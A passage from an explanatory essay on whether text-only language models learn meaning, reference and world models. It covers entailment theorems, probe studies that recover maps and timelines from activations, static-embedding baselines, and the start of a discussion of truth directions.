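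In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and replies in that speaker's place. Small talk goes well, because the octopus has seen many similar exchanges. One day the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

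The story illustrates a general argument. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that because the training data contain only the words, no learner could work out this relation from the data, however clever it is.

Chatbots now answer requests like the one about the bear well, although they were trained on far more than two islanders' messages, including plenty of advice about bears. Their success makes the prediction of failure look weak, but Bender and Koller could reply that good answers don't prove a system understands what words mean, since the octopus was good at small talk without understanding it.

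### What form alone can reveal

Bender and Koller also discussed a learner that sees only computer code, never what the code does. Code does contain some hints about its meaning, since programmers write checks such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which stop the program if the stated equality is false, and they mostly write checks that pass. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could learn from such hints. Their learner can choose any two expressions and any surrounding code, and ask whether the expressions have the same value there. From a finite number of answers, it has to represent each expression well enough to tell which expressions are equal in any surrounding code.

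They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first yes. That string's position then represents the expression, so "2+2" and "4" get the same number.

Learning whether two expressions always have the same value can become impossible when values depend on context. Suppose a program prints whether n is less than M, where M is a fixed number that the learner doesn't know and that may be infinite. The learner must determine whether "n < M" always has the same value as "True". It tests values of n up to 1,000, and the two expressions match every time. They would also match in all these tests if M were 1,001, but then they would differ at n = 1,001. After any finite number of tests, M could still be either infinite or a larger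 finite number, so no method works for every possible M.

This limit applies only to a learner that must never make a mistake, even on arbitrarily large numbers. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of one million. They expect a similar limit to hold for natural languages but say they have not proved it. Their positive result is also limited, because the learner finds out that "2+2" and "4" are equivalent but not that either has anything to do with quantities. As in Harnad's dictionary, symbols are connected only to other symbols.

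A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, gave the learner a different kind of evidence, the exact probability of every text. They studied *entailment*. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. They assumed that writers say only what they believe and balance informing the reader against effort. In symbols, a writer who believes the world is in state w produces text z with a probability proportional to

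exp(α I(z; w) − c(z)),

where I is the information z gives the reader about w, c is the cost of writing it, and α sets how much information matters. They also assumed that readers absorb everything, so that repeating something tells them nothing. Under these assumptions, their theorem states that x entails y if and only if

p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop).

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x, stop) is the probability that it consists of x alone. The right-hand side measures how often people write y when the reader already knows it. If writing y after x is just as redundant, the reader must already know y from x.

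Take "I have two cats" and "I have a cat", with invented counts from a large collection of texts:

| Text | Count |
|---|---|
| "I have two cats." and nothing else | 10,000 |
| begins "I have two cats. I have a cat." | 10 |
| begins "I have two cats. I have two cats." | 10 |
| "I have a cat." and nothing else | 50,000 |
| begins "I have a cat. I have a cat." | 50 |
| begins "I have a cat. I have two cats." | 500 |

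With "two cats" as x and "a cat" as y, the left side is 10/10,000 and the right side is 50/50,000. Both are 0.001, so having two cats entails having a cat. With x and y swapped, the left side is 500/50,000, or 0.01, and the right side is 10/10,000, or 0.001. They differ, so having a cat doesn't entail having two. Both conclusions can be reached without observing any cats.

The "only if" half of the theorem is the reliable one because, according to a later erratum, the two sides can also match when y nearly contradicts x. For instance, people are less likely to write "I won the jackpot" after "I bought a lottery ticket" because it is almost always false, but more likely to write it because it is very informative when true, and these two effects can cancel.

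The test also needs a lot of data. Merrill and colleagues estimated that comparing four-word sentences by counting would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that comparing ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula depends on texts that repeat a sentence word for word. Such texts are so rare that ordinary training does little to make a network's estimates of their probabilities accurate.

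*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance, and better language models generally did better. The theory predicts that people avoid saying what they have just implied, so entailed sentences should get lower probabilities than other continuations, but the models gave them higher ones. The predicted direction worked better for sentences that differed in "and" and "or".

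The likely cause is the assumption that writers avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences in real text followed from the five sentences before them, depending on the source. If writers avoided redundancy, the rate should be a few in 100,000 at most. Real writers repeat themselves for emphasis, like the reviewer who complained of a lemon in a beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon", and they state conclusions after giving their reasons. So entailment does leave a trace in the probabilities that models learn, but someone who trusted the theorem would have interpreted it backwards.

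What a speaker means on a particular occasion can be harder to recover. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, split the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning M, given only the utterance U, into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the context C, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. No system that sees only the utterance can remove either part, whatever its training. Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun. A simple rule that uses the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" is right 85% of the time. Decoders applied to the activations of six models did little better, and all stayed below the theoretical ceiling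 of about 93%. The context in this analysis includes the earlier conversation, which a language model can normally read, so the result limits what anyone can learn from an isolated line much more than what a model can learn from text.

### Three accounts of how a model's words could have meaning

All of these results concern relations among expressions or the recovery of meanings from them. They don't explain what makes a word refer to something. According to the *causal-historical account*, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed, a word refers to whatever its history of use leads back to.

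For example, suppose all Luke knows about Peano comes from one short article, which wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. If "Peano" in Luke's message referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. But the message is false, because Luke learned the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, most people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet someone who points at an elm and says "That's a beech" is wrong.

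If reference needs so little knowledge, a text-only model may be able to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its training data consist of words with histories, rather than bare shapes, and that these histories can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them. They compare the model to Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber where a text screen is the only contact with the outside world. If Izzy learned to hold ordinary conversations on the screen, most people would accept that "Peano" in Izzy's messages refers to Peano.

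The main objection is that, on Kripke's account, a speaker inherits a name only by intending to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether language models intend anything. Among the replies Millière and Buckner describe, Koch argues that training a model to continue existing patterns of use replaces this intention, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass reference on. These replies work better for old names, such as "Rome", than for new ones. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts, and those names have no earlier history to inherit.

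Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, take another approach, the *conceptual-role account*, in which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, although no such machine exists, because it is related to concepts such as energy and motion. People use these relations whenever they write, so a model could learn them from text. The entailment results give this some support, since entailment is one of these relations.

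But a set of relations can fit more than one thing. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water" while talking about different liquids. "Water is H₂O" is true on Earth and false on Twin Earth, so the inferences alone don't determine whether the sentence is true. A word's role might help connect it to things if that role includes perception and action, as it does in the philosopher Ned Block's version of the account. A text-only model doesn't perceive or act in any straightforward sense.

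Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a model's internal states instead of words. They apply the usual conditions for representation, that a state must carry information about something and have the function of doing so. In their Brains Blog post, they explain that text can provide the information indirectly, just as people learn about quarks and ancient cities from others. Further training that rewards factual accuracy can provide the function. Suppose a state carries information about Rome's latitude, and training preserves it because it helps the model answer questions about Rome correctly. Whether those answers are correct depends on where Rome is, so the state has acquired the function of carrying information about Rome's latitude and can now misrepresent it.

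It is less clear that predicting text is enough. The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that this training could give a model's states a function concerning the world, because its target is the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively answer that it sometimes can. For example, a network that predicts moves in a board game may keep a record of the board because that improves its predictions. They also argue that adding a camera is not necessary, and that it is not sufficient because a network trained on images may represent only patterns of pixels.

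The main difficulty with the argument from further training is that people usually decide which answers count as accurate. If the raters share a mistake, training rewards it, and the state's function may be to carry what raters believe about Rome. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, similarly compares a language model with an industrial controller. Engineers tune both until they judge the result a success, so Kryszak asks what makes the model's states special. Training against independently checked answers would weaken the worry about raters, but it wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks no amount of tuning produces meaning.

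### True sentences without truth-tracking

Whether a text-only model's sentences can be true therefore depends on the theory of meaning. On the causal-historical account, they can be true if the model inherits the community's words. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, they can be true if training has given the model's relevant internal states a function concerning the world. On the conceptual-role account, the sentences are meaningful, but conceptual role alone does not connect them to particular things. If Bender and Koller are right, the sentences have only the meaning that readers give them.

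Words can refer to real things without making the sentences that contain them reliable. A program could pick two cities at random from an atlas and print that one is farther north than the other. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, as Pepp argues, the names refer to real cities and about half of the sentences are true. But the program would print the same sentence about Rome and New York wherever the cities were, so it doesn't track the truth. The causal-historical account of reference is especially unhelpful for establishing reliability, because it was designed to explain how people can refer to things they are badly wrong about. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models have any conception of truth or falsity.

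A system can also track facts without referring to anything. The mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature but makes no statements. Even if a language model's words meant nothing until someone read them, a reader could still ask whether the model would have named New York as the more northern city if Rome had been farther south.

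## Maps and calendars: what word statistics hold and what decoding them shows

Newspapers often mention cities but rarely print their coordinates. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested whether the words around cities' names are enough to map them. They chose 50 of the largest cities in the United States and took samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s.

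Louwerse and Zwaan used latent semantic analysis, an early way of making static embeddings. It starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses that table until every word has a list of 300 numbers. Two cities get similar lists if they appear in similar paragraphs, even if they never appear together. Louwerse and Zwaan computed the similarity of every pair of cities. A standard program, which received no coordinates, then arranged the cities on a flat surface so that similar ones lay close together.

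One axis of the arrangement correlated with longitude, at 0.61 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.29 for the *New York Times* and 0.32 for the *Los Angeles Times*. The other correlated with latitude, at 0.32, 0.40 and 0.44 respectively. These maps are poor compared with the one produced by 28 students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a blank square. The students' average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude. But the number of times a newspaper mentioned a city correlated more strongly with the city's population (0.61 to 0.85) than the students' estimates did (0.51).

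Newspaper articles often open with the name of a city and its state, which alone could link Memphis to Nashville. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test with direct co-occurrence counts from a trillion words of general text and got correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. So the newspaper format does not explain the result, although the direct counts needed about 250,000 times as much text.

Similarities also don't determine the map's orientation. The arrangement would fit the data just as well upside down or in mirror image, so Louwerse and Zwaan had to compare it with a real map to find out which way was north. To determine whether Rome or New York lies farther north, a system needs further information, such as how the word "north" combines with place names.

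Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, supplied the missing orientation by giving their program the true coordinates of 1,283 other American towns. They then estimated the position of each of the 50 cities from the towns that city co-occurred with most strongly. The correlation with the true positions rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many towns they used for each estimate. A probe also learns from coordinates supplied by the researcher, so part of the geography in a good result comes from those coordinates.

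Word statistics can even recover the layout of a fictional place. In *Representing spatial structure through maps and language* (2012), Louwerse and Nick Benesh estimated the positions of cities in Middle-earth from word frequencies in *The Lord of the Rings*. Their estimates agreed better with those of people who had learned the layout from text than with those of people who had learned it from a map. A map recovered from text therefore shows that writers placed things consistently, as Tolkien did, but not that those things exist. In *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022), Gatti and colleagues conclude that forming a map does not strictly require spatial computation or a special memory for space.

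### Why the months form a circle

The months lie on a circle in the activations of language models, historical years lie along a curve, and a linear probe can read the coordinates of cities. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace all three patterns to one regularity in text. The association between two months in Wikipedia, meaning how much more often than chance they appear near each other, depends almost entirely on how many months separate them, so March and April are associated about as strongly as October and November. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves their association unchanged.

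Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose that each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Embedding methods compress such a table, with a row for every word in the vocabulary, into its strongest components. In mathematical terms these are eigenvectors, patterns of values that the table multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the summer row gives −1 and the autumn row gives 0. The pattern comes out unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. The table has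 four such patterns:

| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

The constant pattern gives every season the same value, so it doesn't distinguish them, and the alternating pattern has an eigenvalue of zero. The two remaining patterns, which contrast winter with summer and spring with autumn, have equal eigenvalues. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates. The seasons then lie on a circle in calendar order, with winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71).

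As long as neighbouring seasons are more strongly associated than opposite ones, the two patterns that form the circle are the strongest of those that distinguish the seasons, whatever the exact numbers.

The values 1, 0, −1, 0 are also those of a cosine wave at quarter turns, and 0, 1, 0, −1 are those of a sine wave. Karkada and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If words are evenly spaced on a cycle and their association depends only on distance, the components of their embeddings are sine and cosine waves. If the association also falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months and years, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude proportional to

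√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

where σ measures how far the association reaches. Slow waves therefore dominate. The slowest pair puts the twelve months on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. In embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, this curve has kinks at the two world wars, because articles about the wars mention those years so often that the symmetry partly breaks. Places vary in two directions and lie on a curved sheet. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which association depends only on distance predicted slow waves across the country. The researchers found similar waves in static embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model.

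The waves also explain why a linear probe can read off coordinates. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, and latitude increases linearly from south to north. Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe using r components can reach a squared error that shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D), where D is 1 for dates and 2 for places. For places, halving the squared error takes about four times as many components. The proof does not require a network that models the calendar or the globe, since it holds for embeddings computed from pairs of words.

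Language models improve on this geometry in at least one way. The static embedding of "May" mixes the month with the verb, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they looked for the circle. In Gemma, if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

### Why the circle survives deletion

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from lists such as "January, February, March" by removing the months' associations with one another. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they kept the sentences and set the association between every pair of months to the level expected by chance. They then compressed the table for 25,000 words into an embedding of 1,000 numbers for each word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and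 their similarities closely matched the associations the researchers had removed.

This is because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" co-occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more with "August" than with "December". These co-occurrences are enough to position the months relative to one another, even if the names of the months never appear together.

The four seasons show how this works. We can add the words "snow", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest" and give each the same associations as its season. "Snow" then has an association of 1 with winter, 0.5 with spring and autumn, and 0 with summer, and the new words relate to one another in the same way. If we then set every association among the four seasons to 0 and use an embedding that keeps only the three strongest components of the eight-word table, the similarities among the seasons come out as 0.45 for a season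 with itself, 0.22 for neighbours and 0 for opposites. This restores the deleted pattern at 45% of its original strength and puts the seasons back on a circle. With ten such words per season instead of one, the strength rises to 85%. The recovery depends on compression, because keeping every component would reproduce the table exactly, including the zeros.

Karkada and colleagues found the same with real words. They could rebuild the circle from the months and just ten highly seasonal words, but not from the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen". They also proved that the deletion matters less as the seasonal vocabulary grows, because it changes only 144 entries in a growing table.

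Deleting whole sentences would be a somewhat harsher test, since deleting a sentence that mentions December, January and skiing also removes a link between each month and skiing. The circle would probably remain after that too. In a 2020 study cited by Karkada and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues deleted sentences that contained pairs such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies between those words still worked.

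*Reconstructing Maps from Text*, however, reports that traditional embedding methods could rebuild maps only when city names co-occurred directly, although a method that works from stored instances did not need frequent co-occurrence. Perhaps the other words in that study's controlled texts carried less information about the cities than the other words in Wikipedia carry about the months.

### Probing Llama-2

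Three years before this explanation appeared, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* reported maps and timelines inside Llama-2, a family of language models Meta released in 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and of 37,539 historical figures who died over a span of about 3,000 years. They also used datasets of places in the United States and in New York City, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They ran each name through the network, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date from those activations.

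Each probe's score is its R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. On places it had not seen, the probe scored 0.88 for the Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights and 0.91 for the one with 70 billion. For the year of death, the scores were 0.79 and 0.84. Accuracy rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. More powerful probes scored almost no higher. Scores for New York City were much lower, with a best of 0.36.

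Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations that reflect the real world. They concluded that their results supported coherent representations and that the models had basic ingredients of a world model. They only conjectured that a fuller causal model was built on these ingredients.

They also recognized that the map could be an illusion. The network might record only which country each place is in, such as France for Lyon and Peru for Cusco. A probe could then learn each country's latitude from its training data and produce a good world map, even if the network contained no geometry. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and then tested them on that country. The error for each place was the proportion of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location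 than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a learned map and noted that membership of larger regions could also explain it.

For dates, they also intervened on the network. One neuron in the 7-billion-weight model tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, with a correlation of 0.77. When they fixed that neuron at different values while the network completed a sentence ending "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried, which is evidence that the network uses the date information.

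### The same test without a network

Barenholtz measured how well a probe could perform using co-occurrence statistics alone. The analysis used the same places and historical figures, type of probe and train-test split as Gurnee and Tegmark, but replaced the language model's activations with static word embeddings.

For a name of several words, such as "Columbia University", Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of the words. This crude method can't distinguish two towns with the same name. A richer comparison used *entity vectors*, static embeddings of Wikipedia articles instead of words. Each is computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors. Barenholtz also extracted activations from two language models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Pythia-2.8B. The table covers the 5,984 test places and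 4,707 test figures for which word embeddings, entity vectors and activations from both models were available. Order within countries is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
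| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 |
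| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 |

Averaged word vectors alone account for about half of the variation or more. Entity vectors match Pythia on the coordinates of places and come close enough to Llama-2 on year of death that the difference could be due to chance. No network processed the names to produce these vectors, so the information must already be in the co-occurrence statistics.

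The entity vectors match Pythia only on R², however. Pythia, though a small language model, has a median error less than half theirs. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can cancel out many accurate predictions. The comparison also favors the entity vectors in two ways that Barenholtz acknowledges. They are given the identity of each place, whereas a language model has to work it out from the name, and they come from Wikipedia, as do the datasets.

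Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names rose or fell with latitude or longitude, to see what a static embedding of a place could contain. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", which are common outside North America, and western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Southern places were closer to "madagascar" and "dengue". For some of these words, similarity correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of the words is itself a coordinate.

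### Right country, wrong town

Words like these are good for sorting places into countries. Barenholtz measured how well country alone predicts a place's coordinates by using an *oracle*, a predictor that is given each place's true country and always answers with that country's average coordinates. It puts Lille and Marseille at the same point, but its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any language model tested. The equivalent oracle for historical figures is given only the century of death, and its R² rounds to 1.00. So a high R² on these datasets mostly shows that the probe can find the right country or century.

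A map should also put the places within a country in order, and every representation did this badly. Llama-2-7B did best, with correlations of 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude. Barenholtz discarded its predicted differences within countries by replacing each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country. This made the map more accurate overall, raising the R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93.

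The Llama-2-7B probe can't be relied on to answer the question about Rome and New York, because its median error is about three degrees of latitude and the two cities are only about one degree apart. It may well be more accurate for famous cities, but that doesn't guarantee a right answer. A map of this quality would also be a poor basis for truth-tracking through training. If the Romans had built their city 200 kilometres farther south, it would still be an Italian capital with a Colosseum and a pope, and the words around its name would hardly change. Vocabulary that sorts cities by country would then leave Rome in almost the same place.

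People also sort places by region. Louwerse and Zwaan describe a 1978 experiment in which participants misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is farther west than San Diego, California. Reno is farther west, even though California as a whole lies west of Nevada. Researchers take such errors to mean that people's mental maps rely heavily on regional groups, not that people have no mental map. Coarse sorting is therefore weak evidence of a map but isn't evidence against one.

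The activations also contain more detail than the original probe extracts. That probe is trained to minimise total error, and since nearly all of the variation lies between countries, positions within a country barely affect its training. Barenholtz subtracted what a place's country could predict from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder. For Llama-2-7B, this probe scored 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude at ordering places within countries, much better than before. Also subtracting what static word embeddings could predict lowered the scores only to 0.46 and 0.39. Entity vectors might have accounted for more. Still, averaged word embeddings could not account for most of the network's finer geography, and this is the strongest evidence in the reanalysis that Llama-2 has something extra.

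That extra information comes from the layers that combine the tokens and process them in context. The lists of numbers Llama-2 starts with, averaged over the tokens of a name, give a map no better than GloVe or fastText does. The layers could still be computing a more refined set of word associations, as Barenholtz points out, or something of a different kind.

### Leaving out a continent

Random test places come from countries that are also in the probe's training data. Barenholtz therefore also left out one continent at a time and tested the probe on it. Every representation did worse than guessing the average position every time. With all predictions pooled, R² for latitude and longitude was −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, −0.31 and −0.74 for Pythia, −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude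 was 152 degrees, which puts them on nearly the opposite side of the Earth.

The probes could fail this test even if the network had a good map, so the failure doesn't prove that they learned only a list of countries. If places lie on a curved sheet, as Karkada and colleagues predict, a linear probe fitted to only part of the sheet will extend it in the wrong direction, just as a straight line fitted to a short arc of a circle departs from the circle beyond that arc. Longitude adds another problem because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, although the Earth is continuous there. Failure on a continent left out of the probe's training shows that the network doesn't store latitude and longitude as two straight directions that hold everywhere, but neighbouring places may still be next to each other in the activations.

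Dates give a cleaner test, because time runs along a single line. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, the static embeddings again scored below zero (−0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors). Pythia scored 0.11 and Llama-2 0.19. These scores are low, but the language models, unlike the static embeddings, generalised somewhat to periods the probe had not seen.

### The same control for pain and emotion

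Researchers have used similar methods to argue that language models represent inner states, so Barenholtz applied the static baseline there too. One group had found a direction in the activations of 25 models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence ranks above a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, and averaged static embeddings scored 0.85 to 0.88. Every language model could also tell pain from intense positive experiences, but the embeddings did much worse at this, scoring 0.66 to 0.71.

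A second group had asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about emotions without naming them, to show that the model's activations encode the emotion rather than the word. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories that another model had written to the same instructions. Using averaged word embeddings, Barenholtz identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41 to 51% of cases, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A story that avoids the word "grief" still contains other words associated with grief. Both groups also reported that changing these activations changes the models' behaviour, which static embeddings can't account for because they have no behaviour to change.

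### What the comparison settles

Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if nothing equally simple can compute it from the input. The coarse map of countries doesn't meet that condition, but the finer positions within countries might.

The coarse map supports the language-sufficiency position, but that position also has to explain accurate answers, and a median error of more than 2,000 kilometres is far from accurate. Supporters of the world-model position can point to Llama-2's much smaller errors, its order within countries and the neuron that shifts predicted dates. But a high R² by itself is no longer enough to support their position, which is all Barenholtz claims.

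The networks in the reanalysis, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, are also small and old (both date from 2023). Barenholtz recommends running the baseline on much larger models, which may contain more than coarse sorting. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores don't show whether they do. Their R² rose only from 0.88 to 0.91 when the network became ten times larger, but a predictor given only the correct country scores about 0.96, so finer knowledge could raise R² only slightly.

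Tests within a single country avoid this problem. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models with up to 72 billion weights on the 1,000 most populous towns in France. Asked directly for coordinates, the best model, Mistral-Small-24B, missed by 87 kilometres on average. Placing every town at the centre of France would give an average error of a few hundred kilometres, so the model's answers clearly reflect more than which country the towns are in. Decoupes and Guille also trained probes on 100 towns and tested them on the other 900. Among models from half a billion to 32 billion weights, larger ones generally gave more accurate positions. The 70- and 72-billion-weight models did no better than much smaller ones, but Decoupes and Guille could run them only in compressed form, and compression made every model worse.

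Their study has no static baseline, so it can't show how much of this precision text statistics would provide. Some of the answers may also be recalled numbers, since many web pages print the coordinates of French towns. Several Mistral and Llama models made an error that suggests recall. They had trouble producing negative longitudes and placed towns in Brittany east of the Greenwich meridian instead of west. Recalling the digits but losing the minus sign would produce this error, which a system reading positions off a map would be unlikely to make. But the error could also come from how the models write numbers, in which case it would not be evidence against an internal map.

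*How does a blind model see the earth*, a blog post from August 2025, tests many larger models without a probe, so none of the geography can come from data used to train one. The author asked each model whether each point on a grid of coordinates was land or water, then mapped the answers. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion weights, labelled every point as land. At 7 billion weights, separate blobs appeared for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and the largest models produced recognisable coastlines. The author argues that rote memory would have produced specks of land around well-known cities, and that the smooth blobs show some internal notion of distance.

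Readers objected that the training text includes large tables of coordinates. A model that has seen many points on land near 15° north and 13° east can guess, by comparing numbers, that another point nearby is on land too. This is still a kind of spatial knowledge, and the models used it to answer a question that seldom appears in text. But it might have no connection to what the models encode about place names. A model could draw a good coastline but fail to identify which of two named cities is farther north.

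Place names and coordinates written as text do not explicitly encode which places are close together. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added numerical encodings of location that do, then probed the model's activations and found patterns consistent with a more spatial organisation. If that result holds up, training on text alone had left out some of the structure of a map, and other inputs can supply it.

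## Why predicting text can reward separating true statements from false ones

Probes can detect whether a statement is true, as well as where a city is or when a king died. In 2022 the computer scientist Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without true-or-false labels, and these probes could often tell true statements from false ones. A year later, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark put simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" through language models and found that a flat boundary in activation space separated the true sentences from the false ones. The direction across such a boundary, from false to true, is called a *truth direction*.

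To find one, researchers usually take the activations h at the end of each statement, subtract their average μ, and train a linear probe to output

σ(w · (h − μ)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w then point along the truth direction.

This normally requires statements that someone has labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain how Burns's group did without labels. They paired each statement with its negation, for example "The earth is flat" with "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives the two statements probabilities p₊ and p₋, its training minimises

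(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16 to the loss, while answers of 0.99 and 0.01 add 0.0001, so the probe learns to give extreme answers even when the language model is unsure. These probes were often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers. On GPT-J, the only model in the study built like today's chatbots, they were 62% accurate.

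The existence of such a direction is puzzling because the training text mixes true and false statements without labelling them. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that tracking truth could help a network predict text, just as accurate beliefs about companies help an investor who cares only about profit. They don't think this is guaranteed, since some goals put little or no pressure on a system to be accurate. So someone has to show how tracking truth would improve a network's predictions.

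### What a network gains by judging its source

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text begins by calling the moon landing a hoax, its next claim is more likely than usual to be false. A network that classifies the first claim as false can then assign a higher probability to another false claim, such as that the Earth is flat.

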